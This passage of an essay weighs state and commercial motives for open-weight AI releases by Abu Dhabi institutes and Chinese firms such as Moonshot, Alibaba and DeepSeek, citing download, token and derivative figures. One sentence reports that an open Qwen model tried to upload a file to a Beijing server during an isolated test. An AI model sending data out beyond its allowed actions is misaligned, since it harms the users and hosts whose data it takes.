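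The largest release, K2 Horizon, came on 3 September 2026. It is a set of six models, ranging from 0.9 billion weights, for devices such as watches, to 375 billion. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported that Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, hoped it would serve as a "reference point" for truly open releases and wanted to show policymakers that an open model could be competitive. MBZUAI's announcement (2026) quoted him describing the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

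At first the release was less open than advertised. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026, *K2 Horizon*) found that the public could not access the linked training data. On the largest model's Hugging Face page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the MBZUAI laboratory that makes K2, promised to later release the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

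By November the laboratory had largely kept its promise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the models, lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The laboratory provides software that can regenerate the data for the later stages of training. It copied the basic dimensions of three of the models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and used a DeepSeek design for two others. MBZUAI evidently believes that sovereignty requires training its own weights but allows borrowing Chinese engineering.

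A profit motive doesn't easily explain this much openness. A company that sells hosted access wants people to use its weights, but it has no obvious reason to show competitors how to produce them. The best alternative explanation is probably academic custom. Universities routinely publish their methods, and researchers advance their careers when others use their work. MBZUAI might publish its data and code for those reasons even if the government had no interest in soft power.

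### Models for Arabic and other languages

K2 Horizon isn't aimed particularly at Arabic speakers. Cornelißen notes that its model pages list English as the language, and that the smallest model's page also lists Chinese. Several other Gulf models were built mainly for Arabic. Inception, a G42 company, released Jais in 2023 with MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM to advance Arabic language technology and put a version with seven billion weights online. A research institute at Qatar's Hamad Bin Khalifa University makes Fanar. The country's communications ministry sponsored it to enable "sovereign AI technology development". Fanar's team trained one of its first two main models from scratch and built the other on Google's Gemma 2.

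The aim of improving AI in Arabic explains open release better than sovereignty does. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers but accounts for a small share of online text, so models trained on web text tend to handle it less well than English. A government can reasonably spend public money to fill this gap, much as it might pay for a dictionary. The spending achieves its purpose only if schools, ministries and companies use the model, and making it free encourages them to do so.

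A commercial motive is harder to see in models for less widely spoken languages. In October 2026, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a TII model for the Emirati dialect and culture. The UAE has only around a million citizens, so a company would be unlikely to recover its costs from them. MBZUAI also lists open models for Hindi (NANDA) and Kazakh (SHERKALA) among those developed in the UAE. Hindi is useful in the UAE because Indians are the country's largest national group. Kazakh has no comparable local use, so SHERKALA looks more like an effort to win goodwill abroad, or a research project.

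A government that starts building AI to serve its language and sovereignty can still end up with a commercial product, as Saudi Arabia did. In August 2025, Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched a chat app based on a larger version of ALLaM.

### Data centres, talent and chips

A more sceptical reading is that Gulf governments use free models to advertise other things they want to sell, or to get things they need. G42, for example, builds and operates data centres, and a respected local model could persuade foreign customers that Abu Dhabi has the expertise to run AI as well as the electricity to power it. If that is the aim, the state's motive is commercial.

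The hosting arrangements for K2 Horizon give this reading some support. At launch, MBZUAI offered API access through Compass, Cerebras, Amazon's cloud and Nebius. Compass belongs to Core42, a G42 company, so an Emirati firm can get some of the business that the free model creates. But the other three hosts are foreign, and the Apache licence lets anyone else compete with them. A government that mainly wanted to fill its own data centres could have kept something like Falcon 180B's hosting restriction.

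The evidence that MBZUAI wants to attract researchers is more direct. At the K2 Horizon launch, it said that its offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris keep development in the UAE "while drawing talent from the world’s leading AI centers". A laboratory that publishes nearly everything can offer researchers more public credit than one that keeps its methods secret, which matters to a small country that has to recruit many of its specialists from abroad. Attracting researchers is also a non-commercial motive, at least insofar as the aim is to build national capacity.

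The link between model releases and access to chips is harder to establish. Gulf data centres need advanced American chips, which companies can export there only with US government approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Strong local models may have helped to show that the buyers had serious uses for them. But K2 Think, the UAE's most prominent release in the months before that decision, was built on a Chinese model, which was unlikely to reassure Washington about the UAE's ties to China. TII had released Falcon 40B before the United States extended its main chip controls to the Gulf later in 2023, so a wish to get round those controls can't explain why the releases began.

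### How the Gulf differs from China

The Gulf governments have funded the models directly, whereas much of China's support goes to the wider industry. They also have much less to gain from use at home. Beijing wants cheap AI in an enormous number of factories and offices, while the UAE has only about 11 million people. The UAE's own administration can benefit (MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents), but most potential users of its models live elsewhere. Prestige and goodwill abroad are therefore a more plausible motive than they are for China.

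But the Gulf models have a much smaller following. Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads for each K2 Horizon model on the day after release. It isn't fair to compare a day-old release with Alibaba's Qwen models, which developers have been adapting for years, but Abu Dhabi is clearly starting far behind.

Funding also affects how long the releases are likely to continue. Alex He expects Chinese companies to keep releasing open-weight models only while it suits their business. TII and MBZUAI, by contrast, can keep releasing models that earn nothing for as long as Abu Dhabi is willing to pay. If the government lost interest, users could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they couldn't press for a new version as paying customers.

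## The view that open release is ordinary business strategy

Unlike Abu Dhabi's institutes, Alibaba and Moonshot have investors who expect a return. On the business view, these companies give away weights because they expect to earn more that way than by keeping them secret, and any benefit to the Chinese state is a side effect.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has argued both for and against open release. In March 2024, when his company's models were still closed, he said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to open it. "It's the laggards who might do that instead," he said, since a trailing model had no value if it stayed closed. In August 2025, the month after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, he called open release a mixture of belief and market strategy. He said it did nothing to improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up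 that wanted to train a legal agent on top of K2. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, quotes both interviews.

Yang changed his mind less than it seems. Moonshot still trailed the best closed models in 2025, so by his own earlier reasoning it was the sort of company that should open its weights. October 2026 was a harder test of that reasoning, because Moonshot was no longer far behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot sold access to the model first and released the weights within two weeks. But by then the company had also found a way to charge for open weights.

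### Selling cloud services around a free model

Alibaba has the simplest business case. It gives away its model weights and, as China's leading cloud provider, sells the computing power to run them. Joe Tsai, its chairman, said in 2025 that open source "will drive demand for AI", including demand for training and for running models. At a summit in Dubai in 2026, he contrasted companies that only develop models, which struggle to make money from open source, with companies such as Alibaba and Google that also sell cloud services and applications.

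Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on free Qwen models and then rent Alibaba's computers. But the revenue figures don't separate those developers from customers who just wanted more AI computing. Google, which keeps its best models closed, also grew its cloud revenue by 34% in that quarter.

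Tsai's distinction also limits this explanation. DeepSeek and Z.AI have no large cloud business of their own, as Stanford HAI points out, so they need some other way to profit from a release. They seem to work with clients across other companies' clouds. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and according to one count from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies were using adapted versions.

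### Undercutting rivals and sharing costs

A good free model makes it harder for competitors to charge high prices for theirs. Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying Moonshot. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Chinese models need only be good enough for most commercial work to reduce American laboratories' income, leaving them less money for the next generation of research.

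There is better evidence that open models gain usage than that they gain revenue. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) cites a finding by the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that open models' share of the tokens companies use (the fragments of text by which providers bill) rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. It is also unclear whether open models caused much of the pressure on closed models' prices. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) attributes the fall in those prices mainly to a price war between OpenAI, Google and other large companies. Even if Moonshot did weaken OpenAI, it would bear the whole cost of the release, while every other competitor would share the benefit.

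Competition inside China is a more convincing reason for open release. By early 2026 developers had registered 820 language models with the Chinese internet regulator. In such a crowded market, a company has trouble selling a closed model when a rival gives away one of similar quality. Although Beijing had favoured open source since 2017, Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models. But in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models, which Stanford HAI presents as a response to competitive pressure.

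The same companies also save money by building on each other's releases, as in the first of Luong's two loops. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares them to a study group. He says they cannot win with closed models, so they share, and all of them become more competent. This explains why Chinese developers benefit from openness as a group, but not why any one of them contributes, since a company could study its rivals' weights without releasing its own.

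A developer benefits when outsiders improve its model and publish the result. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that others had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as models grew. That gives Alibaba a reason to release small Qwen models. It is a much weaker reason to release a flagship with trillions of weights, which few outsiders can afford to retrain. The finding also fits Yang's remark that opening K2 did not improve the base model.

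### Customers who avoid Chinese servers

Many foreign companies would hesitate to send confidential data to a server run by a Chinese company. If a Chinese model's weights are open, an American host can offer them the same model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2026 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Menlo Ventures found that Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models in 2026, with Kimi alone accounting for 61%. A Chinese company could hardly have won that much American business through its own servers.

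A model that can use tools may try to send data abroad wherever it runs, including on American servers, although a careful host can block the connection. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

Moonshot has tried to make sure it earns money when other companies host its models, which would otherwise be poor business. The K3 licence lets most people use, modify and sell the model freely. But a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 consecutive months. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that some smaller cloud platforms have already agreed to share revenue.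 Moonshot was also asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

Those talks were at an early stage in August 2026, and the parties had not settled how to count the revenue, how to audit the tokens sold or what usage data Moonshot would receive. If the talks succeed, though, Moonshot will earn money from American customers without buying the chips to serve them or persuading them to trust a Chinese server.

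### Raising money from investors

A released model also advertises its developer to investors, who can have engineers test it. Moonshot was worth about $4 billion in late 2025 and $35 billion by early August 2026, shortly after it released K3. *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026) attributes investors' enthusiasm to income as well as technical success. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of current subscriptions and usage over a full year, rose from $100 million in March to $300 million in mid-June, before K3 was released. API access brought in more than 70% of the company's revenue.

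The published accounts of Z.AI and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, show a similar pattern. Z.AI's revenue was 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier, with 86.5% from its platform and API. The gross margin on its API business rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%, even though anyone could download its open models. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled to $116.6 million, with 60.8% from abroad. These results show that a developer of open-weight models can build a substantial business, though not what either company would have earned with closed models.

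DeepSeek relied on money from its founder's hedge fund until 2026, when it first sought outside investors. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) put the round at about 50 billion yuan. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied roughly 20 billion yuan himself, alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI investment fund. Demand for a second round surged after DeepSeek launched its latest model, and the company hired a securities firm to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai.

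### Liang Wenfeng's non-commercial account

Liang has described his reasons differently. In a 2024 interview he said DeepSeek aimed to reach the technical frontier and help the whole field develop, not to make a quick profit. "Open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one," he said, adding that contributing to it earned the company respect. He also thought secrecy gave only temporary protection, since OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up.

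This was credible when he said it, because DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to reassure and could afford to ignore profit for a while. It was also useful to the company, because respect helps a laboratory recruit researchers. Stanford HAI notes that researchers at these laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community.

The state also plays no role in Liang's account. If he released DeepSeek's models openly to earn respect from other engineers, that counts against the state-strategy view as much as against the business view. Stanford HAI finds that DeepSeek succeeded with limited direct state support, if any, and that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

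His company has since become more commercial. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the peak price of output from V4 Pro from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, with a half-price rate at quiet times, but it kept releasing weights. This is consistent with a founder who still believes in openness and now has investors, but also with a company that has learned it can charge for convenience while the weights stay free.

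### Five explanations and a sixth

Kotasthane and colleagues sort the reasons for China's open releases into five explanations:

- Chinese models cost less to train, because of efficient designs and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).
- Open models bring China prestige and geopolitical influence.
- They undermine the American laboratories' ability to charge for closed models.
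- China can absorb the cost, because capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which supply cheap capital, and this money feeds fierce competition among developers.
- Free models create demand for other things China sells, including cloud services, hardware and energy equipment.

Prestige is the only one of these that is plainly a state's motive. Either a company or a government might want to weaken American competitors or sell more infrastructure. Low training costs and cheap capital explain how a developer can afford to give a model away, but not why it would want to.

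The evidence for the low-cost explanation is also weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, but that figure excludes the cost of training R1's base model. Kotasthane and colleagues themselves put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, and no company spends that much without a plan.

The paper calls China's strategy "overdetermined", meaning it has more reasons behind it than it needs, and concludes that it should last, although it predicts that Beijing will begin restricting some releases around late 2028. But the reasons apply to different organisations, so having several of them does not make any single company's choice durable. Cloud sales, for example, matter to Alibaba and hardly at all to Moonshot. Three months after the paper appeared, Alibaba withheld its new flagship from open release.

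A sixth explanation, which the authors reject, is that Chinese companies release weights because American export controls leave them too few chips to serve users themselves. A developer can train a model over several weeks with a fixed stock of chips, but it needs more chips to serve the public as the number of users grows. Publishing the weights lets others supply those chips.

Kotasthane and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a chip shortage explains why Chinese companies release open models. First, they cite reports of unused computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and note that older chips can run models well enough for ordinary use. Second, they argue that if a shortage led companies to release open models, those with the fewest chips would be the most open. Alibaba has the most computing power in China and releases the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to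 keep their models closed at first. Meta, which has enormous computing capacity and faces no export controls, also released weights.

The comparison with Alibaba is much less damaging to the shortage explanation given which models Alibaba released. According to 吕, Alibaba had never opened a model from its top "Max" tier until it published Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August 2026. Before then, it gave away smaller models and sold access to its best one, which is roughly what the shortage explanation predicts for a company with plenty of chips. Moonshot, which had far fewer chips, gave away its best model. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Spare capacity in other companies' data centres did not solve that problem at the time.

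Jin and colleagues offer some statistical support for a link with the export controls. They counted "forks", the personal copies that developers make of a software project to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American-linked ones. However, fork counts measure what developers did, and are weak evidence of why a company published its weights.

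The computing shortage explains why Moonshot needs other people's computers, but even a severe shortage doesn't fully explain public release. A company that cannot serve its users could license the weights privately to a few large hosts, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. Moonshot may have lacked the bargaining power for that in 2025, when few foreign companies had heard of it. It needed customers, so it published K2, which those companies could then use without negotiating a contract.

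### Telling the motives apart

The most useful evidence comes from cases where the state-strategy view and the business view lead to different predictions.

American companies also release open weights, without a state programme behind them. Meta opened Llama 2 in July 2023, two years before Washington's AI Action Plan endorsed open models. It wavered after Llama 4 had a lukewarm reception in 2025, but in August 2026 it released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Elon Musk's xAI has opened older versions of Grok while keeping the newest closed. Commercial reasons are therefore enough to produce open releases, sometimes even of flagship models. But these cases don't show that commercial reasons explain every Chinese release, since Chinese developers have opened their best models more often than American ones have.

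The models a company keeps closed are better evidence of its motives. A government seeking influence would want the most impressive model to spread as widely as possible, whereas a company seeking revenue would keep it closed once customers were willing to pay. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, and kept it closed. Alibaba said it would soon release smaller models in the series, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had opened its previous flagship three months earlier, and official support for open source had not weakened since then, so the company's own interests are the likelier explanation for the change.

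Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed partly to avoid registering it under proposed export rules. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed rules that would require companies to register before exporting certain large models, but would exempt access through an API. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists the thresholds, which include more than 2 trillion weights or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The proposal made keeping a model closed slightly more convenient, but did not force companies to do so. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open release, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the proposal was open for comment.

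Moonshot's shorter delays follow the same commercial logic. It launched K3 on 17 July and published the weights ten days later. K3.1 Pro had a similar gap. During those days, Moonshot was the only seller of a model that many people wanted to try.

Some Chinese developers have tightened their licences as openness has started to cost them money. Stanford HAI found in December 2025 that Chinese developers were moving towards more permissive terms, but in 2026 several moved the other way. Moonshot's K2 licence asked the largest commercial users only to credit the company, while its K3 licence requires large hosts to negotiate payment. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a similar plan for Qwen, and *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) found leading developers introducing higher prices and commercial licences. Goldman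 Sachs has called charging cloud providers for hosting "paid weights", according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026).

Abu Dhabi's institute dropped its royalty on Falcon but kept the required credit. Moonshot moved in the opposite direction, first asking for credit and later for money. This contrast is perhaps the hardest evidence on motive to explain if both developers mainly wanted influence.

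### How a state amplifies a company's choice

The business view better explains how these releases began and how companies make individual decisions, but the state may still matter. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Beijing may have recognised the geopolitical value of open models and amplified a trend it did not start. The record since 2025 fits that account well.

Moonshot's negotiations with the American cloud providers, for example, were a dispute about commission. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, presented them as proof of a rift between Washington's narrative and the market. The government gained a flattering story without paying for the model or asking Moonshot to release it. Moonshot got free publicity ahead of a planned stock-market listing.

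Amplification can also give the state more say over later releases. DeepSeek's second funding round, which The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put at nearly $16 billion, included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state investors may want only profit, as the private funds that invested alongside them certainly do. But if DeepSeek and Beijing ever disagree over whether the company's best model should be open, Liang will have to answer to state shareholders as well as weigh his own convictions.

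## How far free release has brought adoption and influence

A state can gain influence from releasing a model for free only if people use the model and that use changes what they think, build or depend on. There is good evidence that people use Chinese open models, although the figures vary enormously depending on how use is counted. The evidence that this use has led to influence is much weaker.

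### Kimi K3

The most prominent release so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on the day Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, describe reporters and delegates crowding Moonshot's stand. The launch contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests at the end of July, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. API access to K3 cost a third as much as to Fable 5.

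K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so few people can run the model on their own machines. But on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A provider can serve thousands of customers from one download, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model this large.

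### Downloads and derivatives

Download counts are more informative about small models, and they put China well ahead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The lead is mostly due to Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

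Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. Software that fetches a model for each automatic test can therefore add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to all its servers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so Lambert and Brand also compared each model with others of similar size. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. American developers can evidently still win users quickly when they release a good large model.

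Stricter counting nearly eliminates the Chinese lead. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. More than half of downloads were of models released by individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt or repackage companies' models.

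The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports much higher figures from the same project, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Its table lists 2.7 billion downloads for China, more than the 2.2 billion in the paper's entire dataset, so it must use a looser count. Xinhua cites a People's Daily figure of more than 10 billion. China leads by all these measures, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the counting rules.

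Derivatives are better evidence of real use, since somebody had to work to make each one. Lambert and Brand found that China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. They excluded copies merely converted to run on a home computer and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Their measure still counts a student's abandoned experiment the same as a product with a million users, and it omits models that companies adapt and keep private.

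### Tokens and website visits

Another measure of adoption is how much text people process with each model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Chinese open models' share of weekly usage rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. Open models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%.

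Lambert and Brand also used OpenRouter data and put the Chinese share above 70% in January 2026. Their figure covers only open-model usage, based on the ten most used open models each month, so it doesn't contradict the lower one.

OpenRouter has no record of models that people run privately or reach through a developer's own service. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data, partly because its users and range of models are limited. Its customers can also switch between models easily, so they may try new releases more readily than a bank or a ministry.

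The general public still mostly uses American AI. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* estimates that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025. This figure excludes open models running inside other companies' products, but that matters less for soft power than for market share. Visitors to ChatGPT know whose product they are using, while people who use a shopping assistant built on Qwen may not know that it is Chinese and so have no reason to think better of China.

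### South Korean developers and companies

Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, measured Chinese AI use in South Korea in several ways and got very different results. For one measure, he counted 1,845 language models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on a Chinese model, 35.9% on an American one and 14.9% on a Korean one (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*). Qwen was the base for 864 of them, nearly all of the Chinese total. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2%.

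But when Choi surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, none said it used a Chinese AI service, as 김 (2026) reports in *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*. A third measure fell in between, with 14 of 57 individual developers' code repositories involving Chinese models, according to 李 and 唐 (2026) in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*. They quote Liu Shaoshan, the author of the "code-as-standard" proposal, who sees no contradiction because Hugging Face records what developers choose to work with, while the survey captures what companies formally buy and deploy. Some companies may also not know which model their software supplier used, or may prefer not to say.

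Liu's explanation is plausible, so we can't infer from the 49.3% figure that half of South Korea's AI products run on Chinese models, though these models have become a common starting point for the country's developers.

### Scientists and programmers

Scientific papers offer a check on the download figures, because they usually name the models used. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and trained software to distinguish the models each paper used from those it only mentioned. Papers that used a single family of models are the most revealing, since researchers comparing many models tend to include both open and closed ones. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight model. About 61% of those open-weight papers used a Chinese model, mostly Qwen.

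Much of this use is inside China. After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin estimated that a paper with a lead or final author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no visible link to China. Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open models from elsewhere, so a general preference for openness doesn't explain the gap. Use abroad is growing quickly, though, with the 9.2% figure up from 0.3% in 2023.

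The size of the gap is uncertain, because Dunivin could identify a lead or final author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. Jin and colleagues found instead that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at roughly similar rates. Dunivin excluded models that papers only mention, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

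The fork counts by Jin and colleagues also point to use within China. The gap between Chinese and American developers was widest around the time of the chip controls. Both groups took up new models at similar rates just after release, but growth then levelled off sooner among the Americans. The timing alone can't show that the controls caused any of this. Even if they did, the result was greater Chinese self-reliance, which is different from influence abroad.

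Jin and colleagues found almost no references to Chinese models in American patents, although references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude are common. They suggest that companies leave Chinese models out of their patents for legal and political reasons. Companies may also use Chinese models less in commercial products, which would fit open models' small share of corporate spending.

### From market share to soft power

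Together, these measures show a large and growing market share among developers. Daniels and Dohmen treat that share as a means to soft power but leave open whether it works, writing of the influence that China "hopes to gain" by spreading its technology. Daniels was similarly careful earlier, in *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues, 2025), where he said China seemed intent on embedding its technology in developing countries' AI systems and called the competition for influence through open models "an area to watch". Use could lead to influence in several ways, some supported by much more evidence than others.

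**Technical defaults.** Other developers copy Chinese designs, as MBZUAI did for K2 Horizon. According to Luong, DeepSeek's R1 also helped spread the practice of having a model reason through intermediate steps before it answers. Just Security goes further, arguing that AI's standards and architecture increasingly rest on Chinese models.

But a developer who copies a published Chinese design doesn't have to follow the next one. A de facto standard gives its creator lasting power when others must keep up with changes to it, as internet engineers had to with TCP/IP. MBZUAI doesn't depend on Alibaba in this way. Much of the infrastructure around the models isn't Chinese either, since developers share most Qwen derivatives through Hugging Face, a company based in New York.

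The Chinese government evidently hopes that open AI will give it influence over formal standards. Jin and colleagues found that its policy documents repeatedly link open AI to technical standards and shared interfaces. There is little sign yet that free models have brought this influence. Each member country of the International Organization for Standardization has one vote, however many people use its models. Popular models could help indirectly if delegates from countries that rely on Qwen became more willing to support Chinese proposals. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to examine voting records and the outcomes of particular proposals rather than download counts.

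Digital Today reports that Chinese developers train their models to avoid answers that go against government policy. The downloaded weights retain that training, so a school that builds a history tutor on a Chinese model could pass on the omissions without noticing. This is the most direct way weights could carry a government's influence, and it could work even on users who don't admire China.

Two things limit the influence of political censorship in Chinese open models. Most people use the models for purposes other than political questions. On OpenRouter, programming and other technical work made up 39% of the use of Chinese open models, and role-play another 33%. Users can also retrain a model to remove the restrictions, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, publishing the result as R1 1776. Most users won't go to that trouble, however, and a small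 company or ministry may not know which answers to check. It is also much easier to show that a model avoids a subject than to show that its users' opinions have changed.

**Diplomatic goodwill.** Xinhua's examples of countries embracing Chinese models include a Singaporean government-backed programme that built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia's 2025 announcement that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. Governments or bodies close to them made these choices publicly, so they are better evidence than anonymous downloads. But they don't show that either country has become friendlier to China, and Singapore's programme may have picked Qwen because it was the best free model for the region's languages. Joining WAICO was a political step, but its members could have had many reasons for it besides free models.

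China may also be benefiting from American mistakes. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) say Washington's erratic export controls have weakened its effort to sell American AI abroad. If so, some of the goodwill toward China could disappear if American policy becomes more predictable.

South Korean developers use Chinese models such as Qwen heavily, but their government sees this reliance as a problem and is trying to replace the models. It has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a programme to develop Korean models, and Naver Cloud lost its place in the programme for using components from Qwen. In October 2026 an opposition lawmaker pointed out that the government's AI platform for civil servants included a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister responsible, promised to replace it with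 a Korean one. He had warned in July that Chinese developers might close their models once openness had served its purpose.

**Demand for Chinese cloud services and chips.** Alibaba's cloud growth and K3's spread abroad are not clear evidence that free models bring in foreign cloud customers. Foreigners who started with Qwen may account for little of Alibaba's growth, and American companies can get K3 from American hosts. Brookings notes that American companies earn far more direct revenue from their models, even though Chinese models lead in downloads.

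The case that free models increase foreign demand for Chinese chips is even weaker. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia processors. A Chinese chipmaker would gain only if developers began designing their models to run best on its chips and foreign users then found those chips worth buying.

### Whether users can simply leave

The strongest objection to the strategy is that a state gains very little leverage by releasing a model it cannot take back. When Washington suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it treated a leading AI model itself as a controlled export for the first time, according to NCUSCR. Beijing cannot cut off a government that has already downloaded Qwen, and that government could switch to another model whenever it wanted.

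The history of open models suggests that users switch from one developer's models to another's. Meta's Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4% of open-model usage in January 2025, but a year later it had dropped out of Lambert and Brand's figures. The share of new derivatives built on European models, mainly those of France's Mistral, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% about two years later. In South Korea, American models were the base for 79.5% of new releases in 2023, but developers still turned to Qwen. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the rapid rise of newcomers on OpenRouter to "low switching friction". China's lead in open models may not create much more loyalty than America's early lead did.

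The objection applies more to some forms of influence than others. Beijing can't easily use downloaded weights to threaten anyone, but soft power doesn't depend on threats. A government may be more grateful for a model because Beijing can't turn it off. A model's political content also influences people without leverage, for as long as they keep using the model.

### What users still depend on

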